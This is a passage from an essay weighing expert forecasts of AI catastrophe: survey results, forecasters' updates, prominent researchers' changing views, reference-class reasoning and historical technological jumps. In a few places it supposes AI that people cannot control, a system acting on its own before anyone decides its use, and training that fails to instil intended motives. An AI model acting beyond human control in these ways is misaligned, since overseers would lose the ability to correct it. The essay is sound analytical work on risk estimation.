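| Same question, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Chance that this happens because people can't control advanced AI, median | 10% | 10% |
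| Same question, mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Chance that the long-run effects of HLMI are "extremely bad", mean | 14% | 9% |

The last row suggests that researchers became less worried, if anything. The share who put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more also fell, from 48% to 38%. Their average estimate for extremely good outcomes fell slightly too, so researchers may have moved away from extreme predictions of both kinds.

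The two surveys mostly reached different people. The 2023 survey had about four times as many respondents as the earlier one and drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, though the researchers found that adding the new sources had no notable effect on opinion. The answers are also rough. Respondents asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave a higher probability than others who were asked about extinction from AI of any kind, which includes loss of control.

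The 2022 sample was too small to reveal a modest change in worry. Only 149 people answered the main extinction question that year, and their answers had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so the change in the average among all researchers could have been anywhere from a fall of about three points to a rise of about four. The surveys do rule out a large increase, such as the average estimate doubling.

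The two extinction questions also had no deadline, so someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was 5% whenever HLMI arrived would still answer 5% after moving her forecast for HLMI from 2060 to 2047. The 2023 survey added a version limited to the next 100 years. An earlier arrival date should affect answers to that version, but there are no 2022 answers to compare them with.

Still, if a sudden jump in performance teaches people that AI won't improve in manageable steps, it should raise their risk estimates even when no deadline is given. There is little sign that researchers drew that lesson. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would accelerate explosively within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though respondents came to expect HLMI sooner.

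By the end of 2023, language models had improved faster than researchers expected, but millions of people had used them for most of a year without a catastrophe. That experience could reasonably have made respondents more confident both that AI can advance suddenly and that people can cope when it does. This is a guess, because nobody asked them to explain their answers.

### Ranking AI beside electricity and agriculture

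The LEAP panel provides better evidence of whether individuals changed their minds, because it asked its members the same question in summer 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

The question used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the forecaster Nate Silver ranks technologies by how much they change society. Level 7 is for a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is for those of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans.

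Each participant divided 100% probability among the levels that AI might reach by 2040. The expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities, so someone who gave levels 7 and 8 a 50% chance each would have an expected level of 7.5.

| Group | Expected level in 2025 | Expected level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
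| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. This is a noticeable revision for nine months, but not a change of outlook for most people. About 74% of the 264 participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. After the same nine months of news, 15% (roughly 40 people) rose by more than a point and 11% (roughly 29) fell by more than a point. Some of them had probably reconsidered, while others may just have answered less carefully one of the two times.

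Superforecasters started lower than experts and moved almost twice as far, which halved the gap between the groups. Their experience in forecasting tournaments may have taught them to expect little change, but they still revised their views when AI advanced. In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected AGI by 2047 and the median expert by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. The participants and definitions differed, so comparing the two sets of dates doesn't show how far anyone moved, but superforecasters no longer have longer timelines than experts.

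The scale is unusually relevant to the claim about experience because people answer it by comparing AI with past technologies. Among the experts who answered twice, the share who thought electricity's level the most likely for AI rose from 38% to 53%. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose the level of credit cards, but by 2026 they too most often chose electricity's. Someone could make that change and still expect AI to be manageable, since people learned to use electricity safely as it spread over decades.

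A rise on the scale also doesn't necessarily mean more worry, because the scale measures impact, good or bad. A participant might have moved AI up a level because she expected it to cure more diseases. In the 2026 survey, 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

### What the panel thinks about catastrophe

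Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, LEAP members estimated the chance that AI would cause a disaster in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). They gave estimates under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

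| Median expert estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

We can't tell from these numbers whether anyone has become more worried, because the institute published no earlier answers from the same people. The numbers are also hard to compare with the 12% that AI experts gave for a similar catastrophe by 2100 in the 2022 tournament, because those experts were a much smaller group, many had chosen to work on AI risk, and they weren't told to assume a particular speed of progress.

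The estimates do help us work out how much faster progress should raise a risk estimate. Suppose someone accepts the experts' figures for 2100, and for simplicity considers only the slow and rapid scenarios. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, her overall estimate is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

If recent news leads her to double her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, her risk estimate rises only from 3.6% to 5.2%. The two AI Impacts surveys could easily have missed a change of that size, so their stable results don't prove that researchers ignored the acceleration.

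Participants' written reasons fit the idea behind the claim fairly well. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected societies to adopt protective rules after smaller disasters, much as engineers expect people to notice faults in time to correct them.

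Superforecasters thought smaller disasters were likely. Their median forecast was a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. People who expect smaller disasters may worry less about the largest ones if they think societies will learn from the smaller ones.

The next survey, which ended on July 7, 2026, covered the benefits of AI and doesn't appear to have repeated the catastrophe or Richter questions. But one result suggests many experts expect even very capable AI to change the economy gradually. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050. That is more than double their recent rate, but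 far below the 15% world growth that some participants in the 2022 tournament thought possible.

### Four long careers

Some experts have changed their minds dramatically, which the survey averages don't show. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on neural networks that underlies today's AI. In 2023 Hinton left Google because, according to an article in Resilience, he had become convinced that AI was an existential threat and wanted to speak freely about it. LeCun disagrees with him about the threat.

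Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. Bengio testified to the US Senate in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it might be years or decades away. Both men had careers of more than 30 years behind them when the speed of recent progress led them to change their estimates.

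LeCun, who had seen the same progress, argued in a 2024 post on X that it was too early to worry about controlling AI far smarter than people. He compared the problem to making passenger jets safe, which took decades of careful engineering and refinement. The comparison clearly shows confidence in incremental change, but LeCun's career was in neural networks, so his knowledge of jet safety was presumably secondhand.

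Hinton and LeCun reached opposite conclusions about AI risk despite very similar experiences of technological change, which is a problem for any simple claim that such experience shapes risk judgments. Both worked on neural networks for decades, including long periods when most researchers had little interest in them, and then saw the method suddenly overtake its rivals. Experience could still have influenced both of them, but something else must account for most of the difference.

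Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who began studying AI in 1976, fits the claim much better. Since 2018 he has published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and he reviews them every year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says his estimates of how fast research, hype and deployment move were "informed by watching AI and robotics professionally" for the 42 years before he made the predictions. Few experts connect their forecasts to their careers so directly. He has seen many cycles of excitement and disappointment, and calls the present one the craziest.

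Brooks admits that he didn't foresee large language models, although he had predicted that some new approach would become the next big thing in AI between 2023 and 2027. He concludes that his predictions were slightly too optimistic overall. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) judged seven more of them in mid-2026, before their dates had arrived, mostly because he saw so little movement toward the predicted events. These included robots that help elderly people at home and robots that carry packages through the front door.

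Brooks and Hinton have therefore drawn different lessons from the last few years. Someone who judges progress mainly by household robots has seen slow improvement since 2018, while someone who judges it by language models has seen several jumps. People pay most attention to the fields they know, so experts have seen only roughly the same news. A study that counted only years of experience would treat Brooks and Hinton as nearly identical.

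In a later essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that new software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that technologies need over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape an economy. When a reader asked whether AI might be shortening these cycles, someone who appears to be Brooks replied that this was the mistake of thinking that "this time is different". Some of Brooks's examples come from his own career, such as a talk about a self-driving car that he attended in 1987, while others, such as sailing ships and domesticated animals, come from earlier history.

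Rodney Brooks's recent essays are mostly about dates and deployment, so we shouldn't treat them as risk estimates. He gave his opinion of the danger earlier, in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), where he told people worried about malevolent AI to "relax". He thought machines with their own intentions were further away than these people believed. He held this view years before the recent acceleration, so it can't be a reaction to that acceleration.

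For Hinton, Bengio and Brooks, worry seems to depend heavily on how close they think powerful AI is. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed when they decided it was near, while Brooks thought it was far away and stayed calm. But in the surveys, researchers predicted that powerful AI would arrive sooner without raising their risk estimates. One possible reason is that public alarm reflects how soon people expect a catastrophe as well as how likely they think it is. A person who has always put the chance of catastrophe at 10% may say nothing while he thinks it is 50 years off, then resign when he thinks it could happen within 10 years.

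Hinton was 75 when he left Google, and he had changed his mind about AI before leaving, so a long career doesn't prevent such a change. The timing also counts against the idea that a new employer or salary changed his view, although leaving may have made him more willing to express it. The four cases don't show how common such changes are. We know about these men partly because they are famous for disagreeing, and other veterans may have changed their minds without announcing it.

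### Do fields change one funeral at a time?

The physicist Max Planck thought a new scientific truth gains acceptance mainly because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If the same is true of AI experts, average opinion would shift as newcomers replaced veterans, even if no veteran changed her mind.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They studied areas of the life sciences after the deaths of 452 eminent researchers who were still active. The researchers' collaborators then published less in those areas, while scientists who had never worked with the deceased published more. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a living leader in the field.

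This supports part of Planck's idea by suggesting that established scientists can hold back new approaches. But the study measured who published and what they cited, not what anyone believed. An outsider could also be a veteran from a neighboring field, so the results don't show that older scientists cling to their views more than younger ones do.

The average view among AI researchers could change just because so many people join the field. Suppose half of the respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey were newcomers, and everyone else still expected HLMI in 2060. For the average to fall to 2047, the newcomers would have had to expect HLMI in 2034, 26 years earlier than the veterans. Grace and colleagues probably would have noticed a gap that large, but they found no significant relationship between time in the field and HLMI forecasts. The calculation is rough, because the survey's forecast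 isn't a simple average of people's dates, but it suggests that many researchers already in the field changed their minds. The LEAP results show more directly that people change their minds, since the same participants raised their ratings within nine months.

Turnover may matter more for risk estimates. The median of 5% could have stayed the same because hardly anyone changed their mind, or because veterans became more worried while calmer newcomers joined the field. These explanations have very different implications for the claim about experience, and only repeated estimates from the same people could distinguish them. LEAP now has a first set of answers on catastrophe, so asking its members the same questions again would be a good start, especially if the results showed how much veterans and newcomers each changed their estimates.

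## Which past technologies should AI be compared with?

Two experts can know the same history of technology and still give very different risk estimates, because they compare AI with different parts of that history. Someone who thinks of AI as the next electricity will expect decades of gradual change, while someone who thinks of it as a new and more capable species will worry that it could drive humans extinct, as humans may have done to mammoths. Nobody has found a rule for deciding which comparison is right, so a person's career can easily influence which one they choose.

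### One case belongs to many classes

Suppose an actuary wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old man will live to 80. The man smokes and runs marathons, and both his parents lived past 90. Smokers, marathon runners and the children of long-lived parents reach 80 at different rates. The actuary probably has no figures for people who fit all three descriptions, and even those people would differ from the man in other ways.

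Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that it affects every major theory of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. He suggested treating the probability of an event given a class as basic. We can then ask how likely the man is to reach 80 given that he smokes, or given that he runs marathons, but there may be no single correct answer if no class is given.

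An actuary makes thousands of predictions and can check them against each other, whereas someone forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction is predicting a single case. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), making many predictions at once eases the reference class problem but does not solve it for a single case.

### Where the outside view works

Forecasters who take the outside view judge a case by the record of similar cases (its reference class), while those who take the inside view judge it by its own details, such as the plan and the team. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision-makers tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect past statistics, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

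Kahneman had made this mistake himself, on a team writing a school curriculum that its members expected to finish in about two years. Then one of them, Seymour Fox, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. In McKinsey Quarterly's excerpt from his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he calls the accuracy of that comparison "surely a fluke" and says it shouldn't count as evidence for the outside view. He defends the outside view on general grounds, but only "if the reference class is properly chosen".

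The method's best-established use is in planning large construction projects. Collins reports in *The outside view* that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, and that the researcher Bent Flyvbjerg built a database of major projects to correct such forecasts. Planners used the method for London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh tram. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association has encouraged its members to use it alongside traditional methods. The Edinburgh tram still opened late and far over budget, so the method doesn't guarantee accuracy.

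Railways suit the outside view because planners have finished many of them, recorded what each one cost, and mostly agree on what counts as a railway. None of this is true of technologies that might end humanity. Kahneman and Lovallo's finding is still a reason to be wary of claims that AI has no precedent, because people say the same about curricula and railways.

### How a small weight can drive the answer

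The following example uses invented numbers to show how much can depend on the choice of class. The first two probabilities come from Laplace's rule of succession, and the last is an assumption.

| Reference class | Record | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies | No extinctions in 10,000 cases | 0.01% |
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | No extinctions in 20 cases | 4.5% |
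| A more capable species meeting less capable ones | Assumed | 65% |

Someone who gives these classes weights of 70%, 25% and 5% gets

0.70 × 0.01% + 0.25 × 4.5% + 0.05 × 65% ≈ 4.4%.

About three-quarters of that total comes from the species comparison, although it has only 5% of the weight. If she moves four percentage points of that weight to the class of all technologies, her estimate falls to about 1.8%.

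The chip designer and the younger researcher from the earlier example could agree on every number in the table and still reach different estimates by weighting the comparisons differently. She could reach her 0.5% by putting 11% of the weight on general-purpose technologies, none on the species comparison and the rest on all technologies. He could reach his 15% by putting 25% on general-purpose technologies and about 21% on the species comparison.

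A career might affect these weights by making some cases familiar. The chip designer can recall dozens of products that people brought under control, but nothing in her work resembles the arrival of a new species. The younger man has watched software acquire abilities that nobody programmed into it, so comparing AI to a new species may seem less strange to him. This is speculation, because no survey has collected experts' weights. Field's tool and agent clusters suggest that experts divide roughly along this line, but the clusters don't show why.

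The 4.5% estimate is also questionable. Neither class of technology has caused human extinction, so the estimates differ 450-fold only because one list is shorter. Someone who split electricity into generators, motors and light bulbs, and divided the other general-purpose technologies the same way, could turn a list of 20 into hundreds and lower the estimate below 1% without learning anything new about the danger.

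Freitas Groff (2023) got a similarly wide range when he tried this exercise in *AI Reference Classes*. His estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the reference classes. His starting estimates for how much of humanity's current resources AGI would control were much higher, from 5% to 60%. He concluded that reference classes offer a non-speculative reason for concern, but that most of them don't make extinction more likely than not.

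The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize numbers like these more harshly in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A 1,700-fold range is hard to use in deciding how much to spend on a problem. But people who decline to state a probability still have to decide which precedents matter, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a definite view of which ones do.

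### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates three activities that happen at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organizations adopt the products. Methods can improve suddenly, but the economy changes only as fast as people adopt the products. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production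 lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which gives people time to find other faults.

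This is close to the chip designer's view of technology. Narayanan and Kapoor support it with the history of steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and early aviation, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the cost. A pessimist could take a different lesson from the same industries, because many people died in each before the rules improved, and society can learn from an accident only if enough people survive it.

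In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes Narayanan and Kapoor as grouping AI with electricity, the car and the internet. He accepts this comparison for jobs but not for safety, arguing that AI, unlike those technologies, develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They agreed that attackers can do damage without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. Their case for calm about misuse depends instead on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

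Kapoor and Narayanan use computer security as a precedent for AI. Programs that automatically find software flaws have far outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders had better access to their own systems and gained more from these programs than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was still painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major websites. They expect AI to pose a real danger to poorly defended targets such as schools, hospitals and power grids.

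Electricity's slow spread is good evidence about how fast AI will change the economy, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe. An expert could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about adoption and still estimate a high risk of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which includes some of the uses that worry people most.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity depends heavily on their prediction that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI's help. They also predict that it won't much outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If those predictions fail, electricity becomes a worse guide. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor seem to expect AI to be able to replace people in much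 of their work and other activities within a few decades. No earlier general-purpose technology did that, so the post's author thinks "normal" is the wrong word.

The debate also suggests that people can choose a reference class for reasons other than a study of the historical record. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor noted a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, probably because some people found the model disappointing. They thought this was strange, since one product is little evidence about a technology's course over decades. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Neither explanation bears on whether the comparison is sound.

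### Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases

People who expect AI to be dangerous often compare it with nuclear weapons, which made bombs far more destructive in a single step. Their history can also be reassuring, because no country has used one in war since 1945.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Governments could enforce the rules partly because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that rivals can match the leading models within months. They conclude that governments should strengthen society's defenses instead of trying to stop AI from spreading. But if AI turns out to be about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, the nuclear record is less reassuring because AI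 lacks that bottleneck.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. The first successful bomb test was an unmistakable event, and the weapon changed the war within weeks. They argue that the effects of an AI system depend on what people do with it after its release, so they reject the idea of a critical point at which humanity can no longer stay in control. Their argument is persuasive for systems that wait for instructions, but less so for one that could act on its own before anyone had decided how to use it.

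Biological weapons are in some ways a closer match to AI than nuclear weapons are, because the knowledge of how to make them is easier to copy than uranium. An attacker still needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill, and Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to intervene at those steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Like the AI systems that people fear most, a virus can also copy itself, so one failure of containment may be enough to cause harm that keeps spreading, whereas a stolen bomb can explode only once.

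### Faster growth and new species

The economist Robin Hanson compares AI with two past changes in the rate of economic growth. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 65 times faster again. Another change on that scale would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

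This comparison counts against the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past, since anyone who extrapolated farming-era growth would have failed to predict the industrial era. The Industrial Revolution also took longer than a working life, so nobody has worked both before and after such a change. If people mostly trust what they have lived through, they will give Hanson's precedents too little weight.

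This comparison rests on only two changes in growth, and the figures for early humans are partly guesswork. Faster growth also doesn't imply extinction. Humanity survived both changes, although many hunting peoples lost their land to farmers.

The comparison with a new species produces much higher risk estimates. Its supporters argue that humans dominate other animals because of our ability to plan, cooperate and invent, and that AI may surpass us in these abilities. Many large mammals died out after people reached the Americas and Australia, and the Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into Europe. People could wipe out these species without hating them, by hunting some and changing the habitats of others.

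Narayanan and Kapoor reject this comparison because they think it ranks species on a single scale of intelligence, when humans owe most of their power to tools and accumulated knowledge. We have hardly changed biologically since the Stone Age, but we control far more of the world. They see AI as another addition to human power. AI also differs from animals in that people decide how to train it, whereas evolution shaped animals to compete for food and territory. This difference is reassuring only to the extent that training produces the motives its designers intended.

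How often species in this class went extinct depends a lot on which animals we count. Humans have made rats, pigeons and chickens much more numerous. Large animals survived better in Africa than in the Americas or Australia, and a common explanation is that African species evolved alongside humans while humans slowly became better hunters. If that explanation is right, even the most alarming precedent provides some evidence that gradual change is safer than sudden change.

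### How often have technologies jumped?

None of these comparisons shows how often technologies in general improve in jumps. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, began investigating this by 2015 and described its method in *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019). The group offered rewards for suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, then gathered historical data on 38 measures, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of a message across the Atlantic. For each new record, it extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and counted how many years ahead of that trend the record was.

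Explosives illustrate how a technological jump can be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Over about a thousand years, explosives became roughly four times as powerful for their weight. The first nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives. At one quadrupling every thousand years, an improvement that large would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts (2015, last updated 2021) used fuller data and estimated about 7,000 years.

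Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events each put at least one measure more than a century ahead of a clear past trend. They include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missile and a new kind of superconductor. Another five events produced clear jumps of 10 to 100 years, and 48 more appeared to produce jumps, but the records were too irregular to be sure. Of the 38 measures, 12 (32%) contained at least one clear jump of more than a century.

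That 32% is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts searched for measures that might have jumped. The percentage also varied greatly with the kind of measure. The table counts every jump, including uncertain ones.

| Kind of measure | Number of measures | Had a jump of 10 years or more | Had a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 81% | 69% |
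| A technical feature, such as a superconductor's temperature | 8 | 50% | 38% |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 33% | 0% |
| Everything else | 8 | 13% | 13% |

Products jumped most often in features other than their main purpose. In 1858 the steamship *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. This suggests that AI's overall usefulness may grow more smoothly than its scores on particular tests. The evidence is thin, though, because it includes only six measures of how well products did their main job.

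The size of a jump also depends on which curve researchers compare it with. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Two engineers with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the ship was a discontinuity.

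On average, a measure had about one chance in a thousand per year of a clear jump equal to over a century of progress. Someone who followed a single technology for 30 years would have about a 3% chance of seeing one, so the chip designer can't learn much from her calm career about whether such jumps happen. Yet these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress AI Impacts measured. A forecast of gradual change is good for next year but much less reliable for the next century, because there is more time for a jump to occur.

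Some jumps also looked sudden only to people in certain professions. Passenger ships had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in 1919 at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Airplanes had been improving since 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. An aircraft designer working through those sixteen years would have seen steady progress, while a shipbuilder would have seen ships suddenly overtaken. Grace notes that people could similarly have predicted the first intercontinental missile by watching rockets improve faster than planes.

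AI could follow this pattern if its effects depend on a threshold, such as being reliable enough to run a laboratory without help. Engineers might then see gradual change in the systems they build while everyone else sees a jump. So after watching the same technology over the same years, one expert could have long experience of gradual change and another a memory of sudden disruption.

Grace also found that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the measures had at least one fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, an expert who has just seen a jump should expect progress to stay fast rather than return to its earlier rate.

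AI Impacts included only two measures of AI itself. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no jump of more than ten years' progress. Image recognition accuracy also made no jump that large in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network that changed the field, won a major contest, but the contest had only two earlier years of results for comparison. Both series end before large language models became widely used.

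Even a reliable rate of jumps wouldn't measure how often catastrophes happen. Of Grace's ten events, only nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them created a plausible threat to civilization. A jump makes it harder to notice and correct problems in time, but this can lead to catastrophe only if the problems are severe.

### Can any rule choose the class?

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. This works for an actuary, who can move from all men to male smokers as long as she has data on enough of them. The rule is harder to apply to AI, which belongs both to general-purpose technologies and to things that act on their own, because neither class contains the other. The rule also favors classes for which people have already collected data. It might lead us to use the thousands of AI systems already released, none of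 which ended humanity, when the concern is about systems more capable than all of them.

Choosing cases with similar causes is more promising. This rules out bridges and pyramids, since whatever made them grow suddenly has little to do with AI. But experts often disagree about causes, even for well-documented events. In a discussion under *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one person argued that the bomb's sudden arrival wasn't entirely due to the physics of chain reactions, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the achievement, and another person disagreed. If physics was the main cause, the bomb is a good precedent for AI only if AI has a similar threshold. If the Manhattan Project's huge budget mattered more, then AI already resembles the bomb in that it receives heavy spending.

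Choosing comparisons by causal similarity works best when we split the risk into smaller questions. Electricity is a sensible guide to how fast businesses will adopt AI. Malware and dynamite are better guides to what criminals will do with it. None of these technologies helps much in judging whether people could lose control of a system that pursues its own goals. For that question, we can only compare AI with other species, or we have no precedent at all. An expert's career may be excellent preparation for one of these questions and irrelevant to another, which is a reason to ask about them separately.

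A forecaster could also average over the classes instead of choosing one, as in the worked example. The result depends on the kind of average. Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results gave 4.4%. A geometric average, which some forecasters use to combine very different estimates, gives about 0.07% from the same classes and weights. Moving four percentage points of weight from the species comparison to the class of all technologies lowers that to about 0.05%. The ordinary average is right if a weight of 5% means a 5% chance that AI is like a new species. If the weights only express how relevant each comparison feels, it isn't clear that any weighted average means much.

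In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the AI Impacts investigation, recommended that people stop using the phrase "outside view". He had noticed people applying it to trend extrapolation, deference to surveys, gut feelings about probability and the suspicion that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and argued that the good reputation the method had earned from its original use was lending credibility to all the others. Kokotajlo suggested that people instead name what they are doing, and keep "reference class" for large sets of closely similar cases and "analogy" for anything looser.

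By that standard, none of the comparisons with AI is a proper reference class. The new-species argument and much of the argument from electricity are analogies. One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post agreed that calling Hanson's growth model an "outside view" had overstated how strong the reasoning behind it was, but kept using the term for arguments based on patterns rather than mechanisms. Another thought that the distinction had often improved his forecasts and that permanently banning the term went too far.

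Calling these arguments analogies, as Kokotajlo advises, doesn't settle which comparison to use, but it keeps either side from unfairly claiming that statistics support it. A veteran who says "on the outside view, this will be fine" may be relying on a few technologies she happened to work with, and a worried newcomer who talks about mammoths is similarly relying on a few species.

### Extinctions are missing from the record

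Histories of technology are subject to survivorship bias. If a technology had ended humanity, nobody would be here to record it, so any living historian would find "no extinctions in 10,000 cases" however dangerous the technologies had been.

If civilizations on 1,000 planets each developed 20 powerful technologies, and each technology had a 5% chance of destroying the civilization that invented it, about 358 civilizations would survive. If the chance were 0.1%, about 980 would survive. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet would record that their civilization had developed 20 powerful technologies without going extinct.

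People disagree about what those historians should conclude. Suppose one of them initially thinks the two levels of risk are equally likely. If she treats her planet's survival as evidence, like any other event that might not have happened, she should raise her probability for the lower risk from 50% to about 73%. She should stay at 50% if she thinks she has to take her own existence for granted before she can reason about anything, because the record then gives her no evidence about the risk. Laplace's rule relies on the first approach, so the 0.01% and the 4.5% in the worked example don't apply under the second.

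Smaller disasters are much less affected by this problem, because they leave witnesses. If technologies capable of killing everyone usually kill millions first, a history with few disasters on that scale is evidence of safety. The evidence is weaker for a technology that might give no warning. The fossil record of other animals also avoids the problem, because we can be alive to study their extinctions. The only class in the example that contains extinctions is therefore also the one where we could have observed them, though that doesn't make species the right comparison.

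## What would show that a risk estimate is well calibrated?

No test available today can show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3% is the better estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Forecasters usually settle such disputes by counting how often events happen, but extinction can happen only once. We can still test the people who give the estimates by scoring their other forecasts and checking whether their answers are consistent with one another. These tests don't depend on how people formed their views, so the chip designer and the younger researcher from the earlier example could both take them.

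### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, events she gives a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten, and so on. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so if she gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, she hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) imagines a market that gives every sports team a 50% chance of winning each game. If games can't end in a draw, exactly half of those forecasts come true, so the market is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which team is more likely to win. The market lacks discrimination because it doesn't give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the events that don't.

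The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the rule from the earlier tournament example, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. It breaks down into three parts:

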